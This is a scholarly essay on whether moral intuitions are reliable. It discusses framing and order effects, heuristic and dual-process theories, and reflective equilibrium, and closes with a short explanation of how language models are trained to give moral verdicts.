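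The most famous framing experiment is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem of 1981. They told one group that a disease would probably kill 600 people, and asked which of two programmes they favoured. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it.

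It is less clear that anyone in this experiment made a moral mistake. Someone who thinks both programmes are permissible can favour one today and the other tomorrow without contradicting herself. For a similar reason, Demaree-Cotton leaves the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's study out of her survey. Both asked people what they would choose, not whether a choice is morally right.

Order can also affect answers to explicitly moral questions. In 1996, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who is selling a car from a year when the model had a serious defect. Everyone judged two versions of the story, one in which Nick lies to the buyer about which year was affected and one in which the buyer gets the year wrong and he does not correct her. Of those who read about Nick's silence first, 80% rated the lie as worse, compared with 50% of those who read about the lie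 first. Haidt and Baron suggested that people who had already condemned the lie were reluctant to judge the silence less harshly. Whether lying is worse than keeping silent cannot depend on which story someone reads first, so the order must have led some people to judge wrongly.

Irrelevant details, such as the order of cases, change some verdicts more than others. Demaree-Cotton reports a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello in which 94% of people accepted turning the trolley if they read the switch case first, but 78% did if they had just read the footbridge case. The share who accepted pushing the man hardly changed, at 46% and 48%.

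### How many verdicts change?

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argued that moral intuitions are unreliable in the many circumstances where framing affects them, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that we are not justified in holding such intuitions unless we can confirm them by inferring them from other beliefs. As Thomas describes it, Sinnott-Armstrong compared the intuitions to a hundred old thermometers, some of them inaccurate. Someone who knows that some are inaccurate should not trust any one of them until she has checked it.

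In his analogy between moral intuitions and thermometers, Sinnott-Armstrong did not set an exact limit on how many thermometers can be wrong before someone should stop trusting them. He thought a 45% chance of error was clearly too high. He also suggested that moral beliefs need at least a 95% chance of being true to be justified in anything like the way scientific beliefs are.

Demaree-Cotton objects that Sinnott-Armstrong showed only that framing changes some verdicts, while his argument needs it to change a large share of them. A statistical test cannot establish this on its own, because even a small effect can be statistically significant if enough people take part. Suppose 500 people read a "save" wording and 60% accept the act, while 500 others read a "kill" wording and 50% accept it. If wording made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one experiment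 in 700. Yet the simplest explanation is that 10 people in every 100 would accept the act only in the "save" wording, and the other 90 would give the same verdict either way.

Demaree-Cotton applied this method to studies that asked for moral judgements. Where the researchers had found a significant framing effect, an average of about 20% of verdicts depended on the frame. The largest effect, 40%, came from a study with only 25 people in each group. She left out comparisons with no significant effect, so her average probably overstates the effect of framing across these studies.

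A verdict that depends on the frame is still right half the time if people see both frames equally often. If 20% of verdicts depend on the frame, framing therefore guarantees an error rate of only 10%. That is well below the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong calls too high, but double the 5% he would allow by the standard of scientific beliefs. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% stability is enough to give an intuition some initial justification, though she is not very sure where the limit lies.

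Her method also has a weakness. The difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose verdicts depend on the wording. If the wording pushes some people one way and others the opposite way, the changes partly cancel out. The table shows two imaginary populations of 100 people each, both of which would produce the 60% and 50% in the example above.

| Verdict | Wording pushes people one way | Wording pushes people both ways |
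|---|---|---|
| Accept the act in both wordings | 50 | 35 |
| Accept it only in the "save" wording | 10 | 25 |
| Accept it only in the "kill" wording | 0 | 15 |
| Reject it in both wordings | 40 | 25 |
| **Total whose verdict changes** | **10** | **40** |

This kind of cancellation may happen in practice. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions: Are philosophers experts?*, studied a case in which someone can shoot one captive to save the others. When the person holding the gun was "you", 19% of non-philosophers said that shooting was obligatory, compared with 53% when it was "Jim". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the effect would have nearly vanished, with 27.5% for "you" and 31% for "Jim".

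To find out whose judgements change, researchers have to show the same people both versions of a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. But in this design, people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and others may change their answer for reasons unrelated to the frame.

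It also matters whether the same people change their verdicts every time. Demaree-Cotton points out that an average of 20% could mean that everyone's verdict depends on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people always follow the frame and the rest never do. If the second were true, a person who trusts her own intuitions would have a one-in-five chance of being someone who should not trust them. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere between the two.

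*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing also affects the strength of intuitions, and that this is a problem for moral philosophy even if the verdicts are fairly stable. A philosopher who finds one act slightly wrong and another monstrous may build a theory on that difference when part of it came from how the cases were worded.

### The average effect

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all of which described the same options in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, conventionally called medium.

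As with the research on disgust, publication bias probably exaggerates the effect. Many of the results were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues filled in 93 apparently missing results, the average effect fell to 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. That is still twice the uncorrected effect of incidental disgust in Landy and Goodwin's analysis.

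These figures are easier to understand as shares of people. If opinion on a case is evenly divided and people's attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.50 standard deviations would move a net 20 people in 100 from one verdict to the other, and a shift of 0.22 would move about 9. McDonald and colleagues consider moral intuitions less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their averages imply a net change no larger than hers. Their stronger objection is that a difference between groups does not show how likely it is that framing determined a particular person's verdict.

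The average also depends heavily on one story. About 85% of the results came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, such as one with a different number of lives at stake or a different catastrophe. The original story produced an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for everything else. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other people, between online and in-person studies, or between scenarios with and without a risk to life. But only 25 of the results came from scenarios without such a risk, so the analysis is weaker evidence about ordinary moral questions, such as whether to break a promise.

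Framing effects are probably smaller in ordinary life. William Tolhurst, replying to Sinnott-Armstrong, noted that researchers designed these experiments to produce framing effects, and that people usually form moral beliefs about things they see happen. Demaree-Cotton adds that many of the experiments use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. Outside morality, framing has less effect on people with strong attitudes or a personal stake. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child, and he is surely right. But people also face hard moral questions in real life, and the experiments are a better guide to how they judge those.

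Joshua May holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* They also argue that framing would cause trouble even if he were right, because even a modest rate of error can be too high when moral mistakes have serious consequences.

### Are the descriptions really equivalent?

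Two descriptions that seem to state the same facts may give readers different information. Someone who reads that a programme will save 200 people may take this to mean at least 200, and hope that others will survive too. She has less reason for that hope if she reads that 400 people will die. If she chooses differently under the two descriptions, she may be responding reasonably to the facts as she understands them.

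The change from "Jim" to "you" is even less clearly irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton points out that a reader knows a lot about her own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, and almost nothing about Jim's. Some of these might affect whether the act is right.

Thomas uses this kind of point to defend moral intuition. He argues that framing often changes what people believe or notice about the non-moral facts, such as the likely consequences of an act, which in turn changes their moral verdicts. If so, people could remove the bias by correcting their view of the facts, without having to support their intuitions with moral arguments. He and Eddy Nahmias ran an experiment that he says gives this idea initial support.

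McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to show case by case that the descriptions differ, and that framing effects still reveal unreliability where the descriptions are equivalent. Thomas's defence also offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to trust a verdict given without reasons. If a mortality figure gives a doctor a distorted picture of a treatment's risk, and she therefore says the treatment would be wrong, her moral sense may be sound but her verdict is still mistaken. Unless she gives her reasons, nobody else can find the source of the mistake.

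### Are philosophers less affected?

Across three types of moral case, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that the order of the cases affected philosophers less than other academics, even though moral philosophers have studied cases like these for years. In this first test, conducted in 2012 and described in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they varied the order of trolley cases, cases in which the same conduct turns out well or badly by luck, and cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it.

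One pair of cases compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. According to Demaree-Cotton's survey, 38% of philosophers with doctorates who specialised in ethics rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they read about the snatching first, but only 17% did when they read about the failure to help first. Among people outside universities, the difference was smaller (44% and 33%). In a similar dilemma about oxygen, however, order made no significant difference to the ethicists' answers.

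The order of the cases also affected which principles some philosophers endorsed. After judging the cases, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect implies. Among philosophers who did not specialise in ethics, 62% agreed if they had read the side-effect cases first, compared with 46% if they had first read the cases where killing is a means. A person who reads the switch case first tends to treat it differently from the footbridge case, and may then endorse a principle that justifies the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative because the effect did not appear for every principle. If the effect is real, order can shape both a philosopher's verdict and the principle she would use to defend it.

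Their 2015 study gave expertise a better chance to help. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, most of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two trolley cases and two cases like the disease problem, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. The researchers encouraged them to use this time to think of arguments on both sides and of how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case.

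The philosophers still showed substantial framing and order effects, no smaller than those of the comparison group. The delay did not reduce the effects, and they were no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem or the research on framing, who said they already had stable opinions on the issues, or who considered themselves experts on them.

Fifteen seconds is very little time for reflection, and the study did not test the conclusions that philosophers reach after months of writing and criticism. But lack of time is less able to explain the result for people with stable opinions. They had presumably done their thinking before the experiment, yet irrelevant details still shifted their judgements.

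Other studies found similar effects. In Tobia and colleagues' experiment, philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as non-philosophers' did, though in the opposite direction. In a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts showed framing effects in the disease problem more often than college students did. Philosophers do better than others on puzzles such as the bat and ball, where a quick check exposes the wrong answer, but a verdict on a trolley case cannot be checked this way.

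### Steady verdicts can be wrong

A moral judgement can stay the same under every change of wording and still be unreliable. Someone who judges acts by the race of the people who commit them may give the same answer however a researcher rewords the story. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, use judging by race as an example of an obviously unreliable process. They add that testing a process by its verdicts would probably mean relying on disputed moral views.

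Framing experiments can show that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details, but they can't detect an error that stays the same in every frame, like that of a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high. If 80% of verdicts are the same in both frames, those verdicts could all be right or all be wrong.

Disagreement shows that moral judgements can be wrong even when irrelevant details don't shift them. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, 56% of the ethicists said that saving people by actively killing one person is worse than saving them by allowing one to die. The figure was the same whichever order they had read the cases in. If the question has a single correct answer, at least 44% of them got it wrong.

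## Does a heuristic origin make a moral intuition untrustworthy?

Framing effects and disagreement show that some moral intuitions are wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman proposed that people judge an act wrong because thinking about it makes them feel bad. They draw two broader conclusions from this theory, that philosophers "must stop claiming direct insight into moral properties" (quoted in Butterfill) and that moral intuitions, like other heuristics, are unreliable in unusual situations. The first conclusion doesn't imply the second, because someone without direct insight into a property may still judge it well. For example, nobody has direct insight into whether meat contains toxins, but its smell is a fair guide.

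### Direct insight

The argument for the first conclusion has three premises:

1. Moral intuitions come from a heuristic, in which people judge an easier attribute in place of wrongness.
2. Someone who judges an easier attribute in place of wrongness does not detect wrongness itself.
3. Direct insight into wrongness would require detecting wrongness itself.
4. Therefore, moral intuitions do not give anyone direct insight into wrongness.

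Premises 2 and 3 are close to definitions, so the argument depends on premise 1, which the experiments on disgust only weakly supported. Butterfill adds that the best argument for premise 1 assumes that people cannot readily detect wrongness. A philosopher who claims direct insight denies this, so the theory gives her no new reason to change her mind unless someone can support it in another way.

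Premise 1 must also cover every moral intuition to rule out all direct insight. The evidence mostly concerns trolley cases, taboo acts and other particular wrongs. A philosopher who claims direct insight only into a few general principles could accept the premise for all these cases without giving up her claim.

Even without direct insight, a person might not need an argument for her intuition. Many philosophers who rely on intuitions hold that intuitions have non-inferential justification, meaning that they are justified without support from other beliefs. For example, a pedestrian who sees a lorry close by is justified in believing that it is close. Her visual system estimates the distance from cues such as the lorry's apparent size, but she does not infer it from beliefs about those cues. A moral belief might be justified in a similar way even if it came from a cue such as a bad feeling,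 provided the cue was a good enough guide.

On Audi's account of self-evidence, understanding a moral principle could be enough to justify believing it, even if most people believed it because of a feeling. Butterfill notes that the argument's conclusion about direct insight therefore does not apply to Audi's view.

The heuristic theory could still make it harder to know who has this kind of justification. If people substitute attributes without noticing, someone who believes a principle because of a feeling may think she believes it because she understands it.

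Kauppinen raises a different problem for self-evidence. Understanding the word "vixen" includes knowing that it applies only to females, so anyone who understands it can know that no vixens are male. It is much less clear how understanding the words "promise" and "right" could show that keeping promises is right, since this does not seem to be true by definition. Unlike most philosophers in this tradition, H. A. Prichard thought that knowing general principles depends on reaching particular verdicts. In his view, a person who could not see that she ought to pay this particular debt would be unable to see that people ought to pay their debts.

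### Trusting how things seem

Huemer's defence of intuition covers particular cases as well as principles. If a man thinks about cheating on his wife and it seems wrong to him, he is justified in believing it is wrong unless he has sufficient reason to doubt it. People treat their eyesight the same way. They believe what they see without first proving that their eyes work, but they stop trusting their eyes about a stick that looks bent once they know it is in water.

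Sinnott-Armstrong replies that people always have reason to doubt their moral intuitions. Kauppinen summarises his reasons as partiality, disagreement among equally competent people, emotion, framing effects and disreputable sources of belief. He thinks that, because of these known sources of error, a person needs some independent support for an intuition before she is justified in relying on it, so the intuition cannot serve as a foundation for her other moral beliefs. Thomas regards this as a new version of the argument from disagreement, an old objection to intuitionism.

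Huemer's supporters could accept that people need to check their intuitions and still deny that the check supplies all the justification. If a shopper learns that some rooms in a gallery have red lighting, she should check the lamps before concluding that a red-looking wall is red. Once she has checked them, her reason for believing that the wall is red is still that it looks red to her. Similarly, after someone has ruled out bias, her reason for believing that an act is wrong may still be that it seems wrong to her.

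This reply may save the view that some moral beliefs have non-inferential justification, but it does not help someone who has not checked her intuition. Sinnott-Armstrong is right that a person who knows of a serious source of error should address it before relying on her intuition, whether philosophers call the result confirmation or the removal of a doubt.

But his sources of error do not affect every intuition equally. A judge who condemns a stranger for cheating another stranger has no obvious partiality, and few people would disagree with her. A manager who feels that her own bonus is fair has a stake in the answer, so there is more reason to doubt her intuition.

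Whether a moral intuition is justified may also depend on what a person knows about her own unreliability. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that on some theories of justification, a belief is unjustified if it comes from an unreliable process, whether or not the believer knows this. On others, she may be justified as long as she is unaware of the problem, so someone who has never heard of framing effects could be justified in trusting an intuition that a psychologist should doubt.

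### Unusual cases

The argument for the second conclusion is shorter:

1. Heuristics are unreliable in unusual situations.
2. Moral intuitions come from heuristics.
3. Therefore, moral intuitions are unreliable in unusual situations.

Premise 1 is too broad. Someone who assumes that the largest object is the heaviest will be right about a set of carvings she has never seen before, if they are all solid and made of the same wood. She will be wrong about a small lead weight beside a large sponge, though neither is unfamiliar. The heuristic fails when the largest object is not the heaviest, which can happen in familiar situations and need not happen in unfamiliar ones.

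The same is true of moral cases. Nobody has ever had to judge someone for torturing an intelligent alien for fun, but we have little reason to distrust the intuition that it would be wrong. The alien's suffering provokes the bad feeling and is also a good reason to condemn the act. The footbridge case is different because the push saves five people, which almost never happens in real life.

Premise 1 would be better if it said that a heuristic becomes less reliable where the easier attribute no longer correlates with the one in question. The argument would then give good reason to look for such cases, though they would still have to be identified. The argument would also depend less on premise 2, because if moral intuitions are trained responses, as Allman and Woodward hold, they too may fail in cases unlike those in which people acquired them. The second conclusion is therefore easier to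 defend than the first.

Calling intuitions "unreliable" also leaves open how often they are wrong. Suppose that a judge says "wrong" of 90% of wrong acts and 10% of permissible ones, and that before hearing his verdict we think an act is equally likely to be wrong or permissible. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an act he condemns is wrong:

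(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now suppose that in unusual cases he still condemns 90% of wrong acts but also condemns 60% of permissible ones. The chance that an act he condemns is wrong falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, only 10 points above the even odds we started with. The table shows the same calculation for 100 wrong acts and 100 permissible ones in each kind of case.

| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases |
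|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts he condemns | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Permissible acts he condemns | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Chance that an act he condemns is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that an act he accepts is permissible | 90% | 80% |

The last row shows that his reliability in unusual cases depends on which verdict he gives. He condemns too readily, so his condemnation is weak evidence that an act is wrong. But he seldom accepts a wrong act, and when he calls an unusual act permissible, there is still an 80% chance that he is right.

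The chance that an act he condemns is wrong also depends on how common wrong acts are. If one act in ten is wrong, his condemnation raises the chance to 50% in ordinary cases and to about 14% in unusual ones. For example, a person's strong reaction to a new medical technique may be weak evidence against it if most new techniques are harmless and he tends to condemn whatever is unfamiliar.

In the same example, independent confirmation could make his judgement more trustworthy. Suppose that after he condemns an unusual act, we check it with a second method that condemns 90% of wrong acts and only 10% of permissible ones. If the second method also condemns the act, and its mistakes are unrelated to his, the chance that the act is wrong rises from 60% to about 93%. An argument he made up merely to defend his feeling should not raise the chance at all.

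These calculations don't depend on whether the judge used a heuristic, a trained feeling or a chain of reasoning. Someone who deliberated for an hour and had the same error rates would deserve the same trust. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) criticises the assumption that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition. People can deliberate from false premises, and they can also use deliberation to defend a conclusion they have already reached.

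### Heuristics in defence of consequentialism

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences. Critics of consequentialism often appeal to intuitions, such as the intuition that officials must not punish an innocent person, even to stop riots that would kill many people.

Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman suggest that a consequentialist could reply that the target attribute in such cases is having the best consequences, and that people who condemn the punishment have substituted an easier attribute. On this view, a rule or feeling against punishing the innocent is useful because such punishment nearly always does harm, but it gives the wrong answer in the story.

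This explains how people could have the intuition even if consequentialism were true, but it gives them no reason to think it is. In the example of the judge, a consequentialist would say that he mistakenly condemns a permissible act in the riot case, while a deontologist would say that he correctly condemns a wrong one. They would therefore calculate different error rates from the same verdicts.

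The deontologist could also apply this explanation to people who would allow the punishment, and say that they have substituted the question of how many people die for the question of whether the punishment violates someone's rights.

Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, considers the consequentialist view that consequences are what really matter and deontological intuitions are short cuts that usually lead to good results. A rule against throwing innocent people to their death, for instance, serves people very well outside the footbridge case. If this view is right, philosophers who look for a principle to separate the footbridge case from the switch case are trying to justify a rule that misfires there.

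Sunstein does not endorse this view because, unlike factual answers, moral answers can't be checked against an agreed record. He concludes that psychology and neuroscience may prompt people to re-examine their intuitions but cannot show that deontology is false, which would require a moral argument.

Sunstein supports this by imagining that we discover two new human species. The Benthamites are highly skilled at reasoning, are all consequentialists, and have written many elaborate defences of their view. The Kantians are highly emotional, are all deontologists, and have written nothing. He thinks that whether this discovery gives us new reason to accept consequentialism depends on how good the Benthamites' arguments are. If one Benthamite wrote a powerful defence of Kantianism, we would have to assess that argument on its merits too.

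This is the right way to treat the arguments if we can assess them. Someone who cannot follow the arguments might reasonably give weight to the Benthamites' skill in mathematics or medicine, where their answers can be checked. But that assumes the skill carries over to morality, where the Kantians' greater sensitivity to other people might matter more.

### Greene's argument

Joshua Greene, the psychologist who led the brain-imaging studies of trolley cases, goes further than Sunstein. He argues that evidence about how people reach deontological verdicts undermines those verdicts. Kauppinen sets out the argument in five steps, which are roughly these:

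1. Intuitive emotional reactions cause non-consequentialist moral intuitions.
2. Such reactions do not justify the beliefs they cause, because they respond to morally irrelevant features.
3. So the evidence undermines the justification of non-consequentialist intuitions.
4. Non-consequentialist theories depend crucially on these intuitions.
5. So non-consequentialist theories lack support.

Greene's example of an irrelevant feature in step 2 is personal force, the use of one's own muscles to harm someone, as in pushing the man off the footbridge. He thinks a negative reaction to such force helped people live together peacefully in small prehistoric groups. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling the "up-close and personal" character of these harms a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history". A reaction that evolved to prevent fights may mislead us when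 the harm would save lives.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) presents a dilemma for arguments of this kind. They may infer that a verdict is untrustworthy directly from the kind of mental process behind it, which he calls a shoddy inference. Or they may add a premise about which features are morally relevant, in which case he thinks that premise alone supports the conclusion and the neuroscience is irrelevant.

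Greene's argument takes the second route. Brain scans don't show that personal force is morally irrelevant. If we already know that it is, we can test whether it affects people's verdicts with a questionnaire that compares pushing someone with pulling a lever.

As Kauppinen reports, Greene answers that empirical evidence is still crucial, because without it nobody would know that personal force affects the verdicts. He is right that an argument can need both a moral premise and an empirical one. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane add that findings about the brain can contribute, but usually only after researchers have translated them into claims about psychology, such as which features of a case a person noticed. For example, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, may help someone recognise abhorrent conduct in one case and make her hostile to outsiders in another, so knowing that it was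 active does not show which happened.

Berker allows neuroscience a more indirect role. According to Sunstein, he considers a case in which a brain region active when people make obvious mistakes in mathematics or logic is also active when they have a certain moral intuition. That might be a reason to re-examine the intuition. But Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's point applies here too, since the same region could contribute to a mistake in one task and a correct judgement in another.

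It is hard to deny that personal force is morally irrelevant, so Greene's argument gives some reason to discount the verdicts. How strong a reason depends on how far personal force explains them. In Hauser and colleagues' study, far more people accepted killing one man as a means when the agent only threw a switch than when the agent pushed him, though the cases differed in other ways too. But 44% rejected the killing even in the switch case, and an argument about personal force gives no reason to discount their verdict.

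Some moral emotions may respond to features that are morally relevant. Kauppinen gives the example of resentment, which people feel when others use them merely as a means. Deontologists think that being used this way matters morally. If resentment makes a deontologist condemn an act, Greene cannot dismiss her verdict by pointing out that an emotion caused it.

Step 4 is also doubtful. Some Kantians try to derive duties from an account of what it is to act rationally or to respect persons, without appealing to intuitions about cases. Their arguments may fail, but discrediting people's gut reactions to trolley cases would not show that they do.

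### Consequentialists have intuitions too

Greene's argument would favour consequentialism only if consequentialist verdicts were better supported. Suppose someone reasons carefully and accepts pushing the man. She probably starts from the premise that it is better to save more people than fewer, other things being equal. If asked to justify that premise, she might have nothing more basic to offer, so the premise looks like an intuition.

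Consequentialists' starting point could also have an evolutionary explanation, as the aversion to pushing may have. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a moral belief, it discredits their starting point and everyone else's. Otherwise, critics need some other reason to distrust the aversion.

In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Greene concedes that deontological thinking could be right whatever people's psychological motives for it. But he says this would require "a strange set of coincidences". Presumably he means that reactions that evolved because they helped people survive would have to match the moral truth by luck.

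That worry extends well beyond deontology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, intuitionists have typically believed that moral properties are not part of the natural world. Matthew Bedke argues that if moral facts are outside the natural world and cause nothing, it would be a cosmic coincidence if our intuitions, which have natural causes, matched them. This would apply both to the belief that more lives are better than fewer and to the belief that pushing is wrong. Intuitionists can avoid the problem by giving up their view of moral properties because, as Kauppinen notes, their view of moral knowledge does not logically depend on it.

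### Do consequentialist verdicts take more thought?

The psychological part of Greene's case is a dual-process theory, according to which emotional processes produce deontological verdicts and slower reasoning produces consequentialist ones. Researchers in psychology often call consequentialist verdicts "utilitarian", after the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being.

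*A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a page of course notes on moral psychology, describes two experiments that support the theory. In 2008, Greene and colleagues found that giving people a second mental task while they considered dilemmas slowed their utilitarian answers but not their other answers. In 2014, Trémolière and Bonnefon found that people under time pressure gave fewer utilitarian answers when killing one person would save only a few. Time pressure made no difference when the killing would save the most people.

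Sunstein describes another study in which some people answered puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, where the obvious answer is wrong, before reading about a submarine captain without enough oxygen for his whole crew. The captain could save the others only by shooting an injured man who would die of his wounds anyway. People who had done the puzzles first were far more likely to find the shooting acceptable than people who had not. The puzzles may have made them distrust their first reactions. But someone can accept this shooting without being a consequentialist, because the victim was about to die whatever the captain did.

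Berker points out a related problem with how Greene classifies verdicts. Greene calls a verdict characteristically consequentialist if basic consequentialist principles easily justify it. The verdict that it is permissible to turn the trolley onto one person to save five therefore counts as consequentialist, though nearly all deontologists agree with it. So evidence that people reach this verdict by reasoning doesn't show that they reason as consequentialists. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and a colleague argue that researchers cannot call a judgement utilitarian until they have checked that it changes when the consequences change.

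Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested the theory's claim about timing more directly. In four studies, they asked people for a quick first answer to a dilemma and then for a second answer after time to think. Many people gave the utilitarian answer at once, although the theory predicts that most people who end up with that answer first give the opposite one and then correct their emotional reaction. For those who gave it at once, the wish to save the greater number seems to have been an intuition too.

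This weakens any argument for trusting utilitarian verdicts over deontological ones because they are reached more slowly. The utilitarian answers could still be right, since a person might immediately see what matters, but she might also just count the people affected and ignore everything else.

Greene accepts much of the criticism in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023). He agrees that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one and that the theory needs revision. He still thinks two processes are at work, one emotional and one rational, and bases this mainly on studies of people with brain damage. But without the difference in speed, he can no longer describe the utilitarian answer as a correction that comes from thinking longer.

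Other findings are mixed. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) report a link between reasoning and utilitarian answers. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* compares Bago and De Neys's results with a 2017 study by Gawronski and colleagues, and concludes that it is hard to identify any view that fits all the results at face value.

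### Measuring moral errors

Knowing how often an intuition errs, as in the example of the judge, would help us decide how far to trust it. But to count a judge's errors, we need to know which acts are wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane warn of circularity here. If we call a process reliable because it produces verdicts we agree with, we cannot then use its reliability to justify those verdicts.

One way round this is to test a process on moral questions that almost everyone agrees about, then trust it on disputed ones if it does well. We could ask the judge about 100 cruel or dishonest acts and 100 harmless ones, and find that he gets 90% of each right. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane object that a process may be reliable about agreed cases but not about disputed ones. The judge's 60% error rate for permissible acts in unusual cases would not show up in this test. To measure it, we would need agreed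 answers to the unusual cases, but people disagree most about those.

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by relying on weaker moral assumptions. Framing experiments, for instance, require only the assumption that order and wording do not affect what is right, which consequentialists and deontologists can both accept. Finding the errors that these experiments miss requires comparing an intuition with other moral beliefs.

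### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method for making such comparisons is reflective equilibrium, named by John Rawls. A person starts with the moral judgements she holds after reflection, whether about particular cases, general principles or anything in between. Each has what Rawls calls "a certain initial credibility", but any of them can be revised. When some conflict, she revises or drops whichever she finds least convincing, and continues until they fit together.

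Sunstein describes an experiment by Neeru Paharia and colleagues that shows how this can begin. In one story, a drug company sharply raises the price of a cancer drug that patients desperately need. In another, it sells the rights to a smaller company, knowing that the buyer will do the same. People who read only the second story found the company's action far more acceptable than people who read only the first. Among people who read both, the difference disappeared. They apparently decided that using another company to raise the price did not make the act better.

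The comparison shows a person that two of her judgements do not fit together, but not which one to change. She might decide that both companies act wrongly, or that both are entitled to charge what they like. To choose, she needs other beliefs, perhaps about what companies owe to patients or about what makes new research possible. She might also find that she had missed a difference between the stories, and keep both judgements.

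Sunstein warns that revising their intuitions does not necessarily bring people closer to the truth. On some factual questions, people's first answers are more accurate than the ones they reach after reflection, and moral questions may be similar. He also asks whether reflective equilibrium gives too much weight to intuitions that feel certain. A person may keep an intuition that comes from a misfiring heuristic and reject a sound principle that conflicts with it.

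Kauppinen argues that the result of making moral judgements cohere depends on the judgements a person starts with. A committed racist might hold his views calmly and after much thought. If his judgements about cases, principles and people all reflect the same prejudice, he can make them fit together perfectly. He cannot find a distortion by checking for coherence if it affects all his beliefs in the same way.

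Supporters of reflective equilibrium can adopt a wide version, in which a person also considers facts from psychology, history and other fields, including where her moral judgements came from. If she learns that a verdict depended on personal force, and thinks personal force is irrelevant, she has a reason to give the verdict less weight. Kauppinen replies that the effect of learning a judgement's origin depends on a person's other beliefs. People whose community has indoctrinated them may learn exactly how it happened and still regard the process as a good moral education.

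Kauppinen thinks the best answer may be Mark van Roojen's, which combines Huemer's view with Rawls's. Van Roojen accepts that a moral intuition may not be enough to justify a belief, given the sources of error Sinnott-Armstrong describes. But he holds that someone is justified in believing a claim if it seems true to her when she thinks about it and fits with other claims that seem true to her. Because he admits only claims that seem true in this way, people cannot start from any belief they happen to hold.

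This partly meets the need for confirmation, since each intuition can help confirm the others. The confirmation is stronger when the intuitions have separate sources. If a person condemns ten different uses of a new technology because each provokes the same unease, her ten verdicts will fit together well, but they will support her belief little more than one would. Her belief has stronger support if it also fits both a principle she accepted for other reasons and the judgements of people who do not share her unease.

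## What lies behind an AI system's moral verdict?

A person who wonders whether one of her moral judgements came from insight or prejudice can learn only a limited amount by examining herself. Researchers can learn more about an AI system because they can study the data it learned from, ask it the same question thousands of times and change the numbers inside it while it computes an answer. However, they still cannot directly observe why it called an act wrong.

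### From text to "wrong"

Most AI systems that give moral verdicts today are language models, programs that calculate how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. The calculation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the parameters so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. A sentence such as "He was ashamed of having lied to her" carries information about what people condemn, even though nobody has marked it as a moral lesson. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model.

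Developers usually then train the model further to make it useful as an assistant. They may give it examples of good answers. They may also ask people, or sometimes another model, to rate its answers, and then adjust its parameters so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. A rater may favour an answer because it is correct or because it sounds polite or cautious, and the rating does not record the reason.

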